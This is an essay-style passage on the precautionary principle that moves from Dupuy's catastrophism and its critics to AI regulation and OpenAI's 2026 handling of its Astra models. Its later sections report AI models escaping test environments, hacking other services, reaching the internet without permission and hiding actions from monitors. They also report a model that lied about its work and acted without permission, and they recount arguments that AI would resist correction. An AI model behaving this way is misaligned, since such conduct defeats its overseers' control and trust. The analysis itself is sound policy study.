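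Godard attributes the appeal of focusing on the worst case to looking only at harm. Suppose a new food preservative is either harmless or does damage of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and scientists have not yet ruled out any of these possibilities. An official who considers only the worst case prepares for a loss of 1,000. If later studies rule out everything above 1, she can prepare for a loss of only 1. The danger appears greatest when scientists know least, because no possibility on her list is better than "harmless". If she also listed possible benefits, such as fewer deaths from food poisoning, ignorance would widen the range of outcomes in both directions.

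This is a good explanation of many food scares, but people can have another reason to be stricter when they know less. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the minister described earlier values approval at 10 − 100*p*, where *p* is the highest probability of danger she takes seriously. If scientists put the chance of danger from one technology between 0 and 20 per cent, and from another between 11 and 13 per cent, approving the first is worth −10 and approving the second is worth −3. She has a stronger reason to reject the first, although its middle estimate is lower and she has counted the benefits of both. Godard considers two other justifications for eradicating precaution, the neglect of benefits and Gollier's model of learning, and rejects both as general rules, but he doesn't consider this one.

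His objection about resources applies to the minister too. If she comes to see all twenty dangers on her desk as ten times worse, her budget won't grow tenfold and their ranking won't change. She will still have to decide which to deal with first.

In his half of the lecture, Lagadec imagines a smallpox outbreak, a case that is harder for Godard's view to accommodate. Doctors mistake the first cases for flu and send the patients home, and the government may have to stop all intercontinental flights before anyone has proof. Lagadec says that proportionality remains central but becomes rather hard to handle. If cases doubled every three days, a government that waited twelve days for firmer evidence would face sixteen times as many. A proportionate measure must therefore also depend on how quickly the chance to act is disappearing, which is not among Godard's four considerations.

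Lagadec also provides some of the evidence of disbelief that is missing from Dupuy's own two disasters. After an unexpected snowstorm trapped 5,000 vehicles on a French motorway, Lagadec found that none of the emergency plans allowed for trouble in several places at once. When he tried to raise this at a meeting of officials, a senior civil servant stopped him for being too pessimistic. Over drinks afterwards, the same man told him that he had been perfectly right, but that nobody could say such things in front of prefects, the state's regional representatives. Imagining the worst would have helped these officials prepare. Without treating the storm as certain or banning anything, they could have stocked blankets and agreed who could close the road.

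Godard himself describes a "strategic" form of precaution that doesn't wait for evidence on each danger. In his example, the governments around the North Sea agreed to bring synthetic chemicals in its water close to zero within twenty-five years. Supporters of such plans believe that scientists will never know enough in time to set a separate limit for each substance. The governments did much of what Dupuy asks for by basing a large and lasting effort on what was at stake, without needing to announce a catastrophe.

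### Does the objection apply to Dupuy?

Godard discusses Jonas and Dupuy separately from what he calls involuntary catastrophism, in which people look only at possible damage and give every unrefuted hypothesis equal consideration. This is fair, because Dupuy does not believe every alarm. He wrote in 2003 that Dupuy's method gives nobody a licence to turn the slightest fear into a certainty. He calls it a constraint on what people should regard as possible. In projected time, only what will happen is possible, so most feared disasters are impossible.

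But a regulator can't apply this constraint, because she would first have to know which disasters will happen. In practice, Dupuy seems to choose among disasters by the strength of the evidence. At the start of the same essay, he discusses dwindling oil and global warming, and insists that nothing he has said is uncertain because the experts know it. In contrast, in *Les rêves de la raison*, Dupuy (2004) dismisses a popular fear about nanotechnology, that tiny machines will copy themselves until they have used up the carbon that living things need. He calls this a "pseudo-risk" that can frighten only people who think such machines are possible.

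Dupuy therefore avoids levelling by the worst, but only by using plausibility to choose which catastrophes to announce. Once a catastrophe is judged plausible, Godard would continue to compare the danger with the cost of avoiding it, while Dupuy would focus everyone's attention on the danger.

### Effects that are not risks

Dupuy replies most fully to the defenders of proportionate precaution in the same 2004 text, his preface to a book on precaution organised by the Geneva philosopher Mark Hunyadi. Hunyadi agrees with Dupuy that the principle, as officials use it, belongs to the calculation of consequences, and warns that it could become a fig leaf for political thoughtlessness. But he and his co-authors want to keep the word "precaution" and redefine it as a kind of practical reasoning. Dupuy writes that he lacked their courage. He judged the cause lost and retreated to the word "catastrophism",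 which moderate supporters of precaution use to dismiss Jonas's followers as irrational.

His choice was also tactical. Barbara Bordogna Petriccione, a contributor to the book, observes that international trade rules make it almost unthinkable to oppose a new technology except by pointing to its risks, mainly to health or the environment. Dupuy concludes that people who describe all their worries as risks have already accepted the economists' way of thinking.

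Dupuy defines a risk by three conditions: a possible harm that people agree is bad, some degree of likelihood, and a group of people whose loss of well-being measures the harm. He thinks the most important effects of nanotechnology meet none of these conditions. The US National Science Foundation had predicted that the field would bring a "change of civilisation", but nobody could say whether this would be good or bad, let alone give it a probability. Dupuy also mentions effects on power, such as a few companies coming to own the means of producing life, and the blurring of the line between living things and machines. When a French ministry declared in a brochure that the benefits of nanotechnology far outweighed the drawbacks, he replied that nobody could have done the calculation.

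This is a stronger complaint about proportionality than his question about the coefficient. Godard's four considerations help an official decide about a preservative, but they give her no way to compare the value of longer lives with a change in what people think a human being is. The complaint also applies to Dupuy's own proposal. If we can't tell whether a change of civilisation would be good or bad, nobody can announce it as a catastrophe. To discuss whether they want it, people need a public debate rather than a frightening image of the future.

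### The half of Jonas that Dupuy left out

Larrère (2003), in *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, finds two ideas in Jonas that later writers separated. One is that people need an ethical mastery of their technical mastery over nature. Writers who took up this idea interpreted it politically and concluded that citizens should take part in choosing technologies. The other is the threat of catastrophe, with the advice to act on the worst scenario. Dupuy took up the second idea and tried to show that acting on the worst scenario could be rational. Larrère thinks both interpretations have limits, which people can overcome only by understanding nature as complex.

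Her division helps explain what Dupuy's version lacks. If people think only about avoiding the end of humanity, they have no reason to ask who decides about less extreme changes, or who benefits from them. Dupuy does discuss power, as his list of effects shows, but catastrophism gives him no method for dealing with it.

The best-known French case for involving citizens is *Agir dans un monde incertain* (2001), by the sociologists Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe. Dumont, in *Du métro parisien au Tgv Sud-Est*, describes the book's subject as the controversies that form around technical objects. Callon and his colleagues think these controversies are useful because the people who live with a technology often notice effects that specialists miss. They recommend "measured action", in which governments make a series of small, reversible decisions and keep the rejected options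 open in case new facts or new groups appear.

One of their main examples is nuclear waste. In the late 1980s, French engineers looked for a place to bury it and met fierce protests from local people. Parliament responded in 1991 with a law that postponed the decision for fifteen years and ordered research into three solutions, including long-term storage near the surface. The delay gave people who distrusted burial some influence over what scientists studied. In 2006 Parliament chose deep burial after all, but required that later generations be able to reverse it.

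Dupuy writes in his preface that the appeal to democracy is too often an alibi for avoiding deeper questions, and that nobody can settle the meaning of existence by a vote. He may be right about that, but residents who object to a waste dump are raising a more modest question. His own procedure with Grinbaum is also closer to measured action than his preface suggests, since they want the public to help work out the image of the future and everyone to keep revising it.

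A more serious problem is that measured action can be too slow. The French waste agency did not apply for permission to build its underground store until 2023, more than thirty years after the law. That delay kept the options open, because the waste could be stored under guard in surface buildings. But the carbon dioxide a country emits while it deliberates stays in the air for centuries, so postponing a decision on the climate closes some options.

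### When precaution forbids itself

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to any rule that concentrates on the dangers of acting. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein (2010) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he considers so reasonable that they are almost banal. He criticizes a strong version, which requires officials to regulate whenever a danger to health, safety or nature is minimally plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high.

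Sunstein argues that this rule forbids the steps it requires. If officials ban nuclear power because a reactor might explode, the country may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet. The rule therefore forbids the ban, because the ban creates a plausible danger. It also forbids doing nothing, since the reactor is still dangerous. Sunstein concludes that the rule seems to give guidance only to people who ignore some of the dangers.

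Godard gives a smaller example from French farming. Some food companies stopped buying vegetables grown on land where farmers had spread sewage sludge, because they feared customers would refuse them. If enough companies did this, towns would have to burn the sludge instead, at about twice the cost. Nobody had shown that burning it was safer, so the companies had protected themselves against a scandal without necessarily protecting anyone's health.

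Sunstein's argument defeats a rule that forbids every dangerous option, but not one that compares them. Maximin, for example, compares worst outcomes and so always recommends something. Proportionate precaution also compares options, so the argument doesn't defeat it either. Sunstein himself reads "proportionate" in the French Charter as an invitation to balance costs, benefits and competing risks. Like Dupuy, he asks how a measure can be proportionate to an unknown danger, but he treats the difficulty as a reason to weigh these factors carefully. He still wants officials to give special attention to irreversible and potentially catastrophic harm.

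In 2002, the American philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection to the argument that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to prevent it. He compares this argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because they might otherwise lose an infinite reward. Critics of Pascal reply that a different god might punish believers. Similarly, someone who is told that a possible climate catastrophe justifies drastic cuts in emissions can reply that the cuts might ruin the world economy and lead to a nuclear war. Since both catastrophes are possible, the argument supports both making the cuts and not making them.

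Suppose an action has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, not acting has a chance *q* of causing another, and either would cost *L*. Leaving everything else aside, acting is better only if:

*p* × *L* < *q* × *L*

If *L* is finite, it cancels out, and the comparison depends only on which catastrophe is more likely. If *L* is infinite, both expected losses are infinite and can't be compared, as with the infinite losses in Taleb and colleagues' argument from ruin. Anyone who dismisses the nuclear war as far-fetched must therefore argue that it is much less likely than serious warming. That is a good answer, and Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is a version of it, but it relies on how likely the catastrophes are, not merely on their being possible.

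Rival catastrophes also appear in real disputes. Dupuy complains in his preface that official reports on nanotechnology mention the risk of "not being in the race" before any other. He says that governments' terror of losing jobs, growth and military strength to their competitors settled the question from the start. A government that adopted his own method could likewise let a feared disaster end a debate before anyone had examined the alternatives.

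### Reactors, coal and the climate

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power shows how focusing on one possible catastrophe can increase other harms. In 2010 the government extended its reactors' working lives. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, it closed eight of them within months and set dates for the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. Fukushima made a disaster believable in a way decades of reports had not, much as Dupuy would expect. But coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power over the following years. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Few people noticed these deaths, because they were scattered among hospitals and looked like ordinary heart and lung disease.

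A simplified example with invented figures shows how much a decision depends on which disaster people focus on. A country needs new power stations, and coal and nuclear power cost the same. Coal plants would raise the chance of a climate disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that disaster would cost 10,000. Reactors would carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing 300. Wind and solar farms with storage would cost 6 more than either and carry a 2 per cent chance of a long blackout costing 50.

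| Option | Average loss | Loss if only the reactor accident counts, as certain | Loss if only the climate disaster counts, as certain | Loss if every disaster counts, as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reactors | 3 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Wind and solar with storage | 7 | 6 | 6 | 56 |

Officials who focus only on a reactor accident build coal plants, while those who focus only on the climate build reactors. Officials who treat every disaster as certain to follow from the option that could cause it choose wind and solar, as they would under maximin. Those who compare average losses choose reactors, but would switch to wind and solar if the chance of an accident were above about 2.3 per cent. Officials who focus on a single disaster never have to consider whether the chance is that high, because their choice of disaster has already decided which plants they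 build. People who read only these officials' account won't see what it leaves out.

Dupuy would object that he never looked at one danger in isolation. In his 2003 essay he considers nuclear power, with its waste and the threat of terrorism, and then coal, which he says people must resist because of the climate. He expects renewable energy to be "cruelly insufficient", and thinks nanotechnology might capture the sun's energy but would create enormous risks of its own. He concludes that the rich countries must give up their way of life. He focuses on a general collapse that several causes could bring about, including both nuclear power and coal.

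This protects him from the German mistake, but a minister can't decide which power station to build by considering a collapse with so many causes. She can conclude that her country should use less energy, but Dupuy doesn't examine the dangers of that choice as closely as the others. He writes that the world can halve its emissions only if poorer countries do not follow the rich countries' model of growth. Since 2003 hundreds of millions of people in China and India have escaped extreme poverty, largely through growth that relied on coal. If their governments had stopped that growth to prevent the collapse, many of those people would have stayed poor and died younger. His forecast about renewable energy has also proved too pessimistic, since wind and solar power supplied about 15 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. A government that had treated his image of the future as fixed might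 have had little reason to invest in either.

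## Precaution in the rules for advanced AI

Dupuy developed his critique using the cases of nuclear power, the climate and nanotechnology, years before any government had rules for advanced AI. Those rules are a good test of the critique because, if precaution is only probabilistic risk management, we would expect them to make action depend on a probability, even for disasters that have never happened.

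### The European Union's definition of risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, seems at first to confirm Dupuy's critique. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, the same two quantities that a cost-benefit analyst multiplies. The definition also covers dangers with no observed frequencies, for which a company has to use a subjective probability, as Dupuy and Grinbaum would predict.

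But the definition matters less than it seems to, because lawmakers chose the Act's risk tiers in advance. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from prohibited to largely unregulated. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will generally have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, even if it thinks its product is almost harmless.

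The Act classifies general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as posing "systemic risk" if their capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. Officials can count these steps without knowing whether the model will ever hurt anyone, much as they can test how long a chemical persists.

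### What companies must estimate

The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that signs must identify its model's systemic risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable before it puts the model on the market.

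The preamble of the safety chapter cites the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The word "yet" implies that uncertainty is a gap research will fill, which is Dupuy's complaint about the Barnier law. The practical consequence also supports his critique, since signatories agree to extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. This is sensible, but extrapolation works best when trends continue, and Dupuy worries about events that break with them.

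Measure 3.4 is the clearest evidence for Dupuy's diagnosis. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for every systemic risk they identify. They don't have to use percentages. One permitted format is a grid in which a company might enter "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

People can agree on words like these and still disagree widely about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Two companies that both enter "unlikely" may differ just as much.

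The decision to proceed, however, depends on tiers of risk, which Measure 4.1 requires a company to define in terms of its models' capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. A company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four specified in the Code: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

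The company also has to add a safety margin. Suppose it sets a tier at the point where half of a group of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. In tests of a new model, 35 per cent succeed. But success rates with earlier models rose by up to 20 percentage points after release, as users found better ways to work with them. The company should therefore treat the new model's rate as 55 per cent and apply the stricter safeguards. It can do this without knowing how likely an attack is.

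If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced them. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer therefore bears a mild form of the burden of proof placed on pesticide makers but, unlike them, writes its own standard of acceptability.

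### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. The second threshold therefore covers the kind of catastrophe that concerns Dupuy.

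In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company had tested whether the agent could help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the threshold for "High". The *ChatGPT agent system card* says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this but activated the safeguards as "a precautionary approach". *GPT-5* reports the same decision in nearly the same words for the company's next major model. In February 2026 OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

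The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, praised the first of these decisions. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other developers adopt the practice of classifying a system as "High" without definitive evidence.

OpenAI went further with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security and stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported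 that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

This comes close to the rule that a legal officer proposed to the French Conseil d'État, under which people must treat a hypothesis as valid until someone refutes it. Godard had good reason to reject that as a general rule, but it is easier to defend here because the hypothesis was narrow and the test results already pointed towards it. The measures were also temporary, and OpenAI kept testing. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the "Critical" threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The sequence is much like what Article 5 of the French Charter requires of public authorities, except that a company imposed it on itself.

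An economist could still describe the decision as a calculation. Suppose treating a harmless model as "Critical" costs *D* in delay, and treating a "Critical" model as harmless costs *H*. The company should apply the safeguards whenever its probability that the model is "Critical" exceeds:

*D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 19 times *D*, the limit is 5 per cent, which fairly translates "cannot rule out". Dupuy and Grinbaum could say that precaution has turned back into cost-benefit analysis. But the company didn't need the formula, because an engineer who put the probability at 10 per cent would have agreed with one who put it at 90 that it couldn't be ruled out. The formula also concerns what the model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is, and people can test only the first.

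OpenAI's framework supports Dupuy more in what it omits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody can measure, however grave, doesn't trigger any safeguards. OpenAI placed several such dangers, including models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, on a list for further research. It intends to develop tests for them, but until it does, they are like Dupuy's unprecedented catastrophes.

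### Rules that a company can change

No court can hold OpenAI to its framework as the European judges held the Council to the law in the Pfizer case. Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the thresholds may change. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the AI Act, and notes there that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

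Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, pledged in an earlier policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Dupuy might take this as an example of people who know about a danger but cannot believe in it. But Anthropic's leaders have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. A simpler explanation is that a company that pauses alone, like a government that cuts its emissions while others don't, bears the whole burden, and a competitor may soon build a similar model anyway.

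### Forbidden until shown to be safe

The strongest precautionary proposal for AI does not use probabilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at practically every mental task. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

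The institute had asked for much less in March 2023, when it called for a six-month pause. A pause is a provisional measure, like the minister's wait for research. The 2025 statement resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, because those who want to build the technology have to persuade everyone else first.

Critics can object, as they do to other strong versions of the principle, that nobody can prove complete safety. The signatories ask only for broad agreement among scientists, which is less than proof but may still be unattainable. If researchers keep disagreeing about the danger as much as they do now, the prohibition will be permanent in practice. It is also hard to say where superintelligence begins, and a developer could approach it in small steps that each look permissible.

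Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option is weaker here, because the prohibition covers one technology and would not affect existing AI systems. The ban would still have drawbacks, since a superintelligent system might cure diseases, and a country that secretly ignored the ban could gain a dangerous advantage.

Public support is the more unusual condition. People could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe, for instance because they did not want machines to take over most human work. Requiring public support therefore addresses Dupuy's complaint that official debates reduce every worry to a risk.

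The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They point out that experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause extinction but generally accept that the chance is not zero. They argue that this uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, because the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They also base the duty on states' obligation to protect the right to life.

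The second step is open to dispute. In the growth hormones case, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become general international law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. The first step is too weak as it stands, because almost every danger has a probability above zero. Most of Druzin and colleagues' case for a duty therefore depends on whether they have a plausible account of how AI could cause extinction.

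They also criticise the AI Act for not addressing extinction directly. The Act's wording does not, but the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess loss of control, among other dangers. A California bill came closer to what they want. They quote a legislative analysis of it that refers to harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

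### The evidence dilemma

Newsom's objection conflicts with the bill's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and first published in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to reduce the harm at all.

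The AI Act shows how easily this can happen. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely addressed. The Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed. Companies can react faster. In less than a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a "Critical" capability to finding one.

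The report describes two ways to soften the dilemma. Developers can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or they can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it. Capability thresholds, an example of the first, let people argue about the measures before the danger arrives and save time afterwards.

This helps only if the evidence comes before the harm. A test for cyber capabilities can provide that evidence in time, because engineers can let a model attack copies of real systems. It is much harder to test whether a model would escape human control, since a model that could do so might behave well while people were watching. Dupuy's warning that the alarm goes off too late could be right about that danger.

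### How far the estimates diverge

A government that wanted to base its rules on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to choose among very different estimates. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance below 0.01 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, puts it above 95 per cent. Hinton has put it at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years.

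Larger groups disagree too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term events. The median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. They spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading others, but their views hardly moved closer.

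The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey asked other respondents how likely this was to happen *because people could not control AI*, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Druzin and colleagues mistakenly combine two surveys when they report that over a third of researchers feared a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war and that these same people put the odds at 10 per cent or higher. The survey about nuclear war asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

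Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a more orderly way to reach an estimate. They list four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

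Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability, they suppose that the earlier safeguards have failed and ask how likely the next one is to fail as well. If *f*₁ to *f*₄ are these probabilities, the chance of destruction is:

*f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

If someone thinks each safeguard has an even chance of failing, the result is about 6 per cent. An optimist who lowers each number to 30 per cent gets 0.8 per cent, and a pessimist who raises each to 70 per cent gets 24 per cent. Neither holds extreme views on the individual safeguards, but the pessimist's result is thirty times the optimist's. This partly explains why intelligent people disagree so widely. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a period of a few thousand years and count a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figure is not comparable with a forecast of extinction by 2100.

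The divergence matters most for a rule that needs a single number. Suppose the minister's technology is still worth 10 if it is safe, but now causes a loss of 990 if it is dangerous. Approval is worth 10 − 1,000*p*. If she can wait and learn whether it is safe, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − *p*).

| Whose estimate she uses | Chance of catastrophe | Allow at once | Wait, learn the truth, allow only if safe |
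|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 0.01% | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Median AI expert in the same tournament | 3% | −20 | 7.8 |
| Hinton, middle of his range | 15% | −140 | 6.8 |
| Yudkowsky | 95% | −940 | 0.4 |

If she has to choose between immediate approval and a permanent ban, which is worth 0, she would approve based on the superforecasters' forecast but not the experts'. If she can wait for good research, the exact number matters much less, as in the earlier example, and every forecast in the table except LeCun's leads to the same decision.

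### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In a 2024 essay, they argued that people can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar events, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but there are none for AI. The second is to derive the probability from a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for AI. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement, but nobody can check their skill at predicting rare catastrophes.

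Forecasts of remote dangers are difficult to check, even when there are many of them. A common scoring rule penalises forecasters by the square of their error. If the true chance of an event is 0.01 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, her estimate is a hundred times too high, but her expected penalty rises by only about 0.0001. If she says 50 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent, it rises by 0.04, roughly 400 times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score and still exaggerate every remote danger.

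Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Dupuy that such probabilities have no foundation. But whereas Dupuy wants people to fix their attention on the catastrophe, they think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a ban on powerful models would need a better justification than a guessed probability.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. Governments would fund defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. These measures are useful even if AI proves less dangerous than people fear. The paper argues that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile, because a single failure or theft would do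 more damage and fewer people would be able to work on defences.

Supporters of stricter limits can reply that resilience depends on surviving the first failure. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack and protect them better next time, but some AI dangers may not allow a second attempt. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever goal the system ends up with, it can pursue that goal better if nobody switches it off or changes it, so it has a reason to resist correction. A system much more capable than people might succeed in resisting, and people would then be unable to recover.

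Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive advanced AI has to rely on some story about how, such as a worldwide ban or perfect oversight. These stories may be just as speculative as the ones about AI destroying humanity, which sceptics usually attack for being speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification then applies to permitting AI as well as to restricting it.

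This reply shows that it is unreasonable to treat an unknown probability as zero, but not that governments should ban anything. In a free society, anyone who wants a prohibition normally has to justify it, and two speculative stories don't justify one. The case for limits is strongest where there is a measured capability and the harm would be irreversible. Where people can repair the damage, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument. A developer can also combine the two approaches, for example by giving a model with dangerous cyber skills first to the people who defend computer systems.

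### Starting and stopping

Dupuy's diagnosis fits the AI Act's definition of risk, the Code's duty to estimate probabilities, and the Code's assumption that science will eventually complete the assessment. The capability tiers, OpenAI's precautionary classifications and the call to prohibit superintelligence count against it, because none of them makes action depend on a probability of catastrophe.

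The decision to start a precaution often differs from the decision to end it. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because it could not rule something out. To release the model, it had to judge that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which requires some idea of how likely they are to fail and what would follow. Under the Code, a capability can likewise trigger stricter measures, but the company must then decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

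Dupuy's critique is therefore most persuasive in cases where a company or government wants to go ahead. A developer can measure how often a safeguard blocks known attacks, but it cannot count the attacks that nobody has tried. The superintelligence statement avoids this problem by refusing permission until scientists agree, but no government has adopted that rule. Developers that have adopted weaker rules still decide for themselves how much danger remains.

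## Dupuy's method tested on a decision about AI training

In late September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how much danger was acceptable. It had paused the training of its most capable models after one of them accessed the internet without permission, and it needed a reason to resume. The catastrophe people feared most, a model that permanently escapes human control, had never happened, but several smaller failures had.

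### Two pauses and a cancelled release

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

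In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

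Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

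In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those whose training it had paused. The company's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking for permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in his blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

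OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it did not claim to have a complete one.

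The journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes how OpenAI wants to use safety cases for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. One employee writes the case, and another writes a dissent, looking for gaps in the case and independently assessing the risk. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

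These rules specify who decides and what they must read, but not how much risk is too much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's managers therefore still needed a way to decide how much risk was acceptable.

### Expected value

Invented values help to compare the possible procedures: 10 for a successful training run, −0.1 for an eleven-day delay, and −100,000 for permanent loss of control over a model.

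An economist at OpenAI would first ask whether the repairs were worth the delay. If they halve the chance of catastrophe, they are worth it whenever that chance was above 2 in a million:

0.1 / (0.5 × 100,000) = 0.000002

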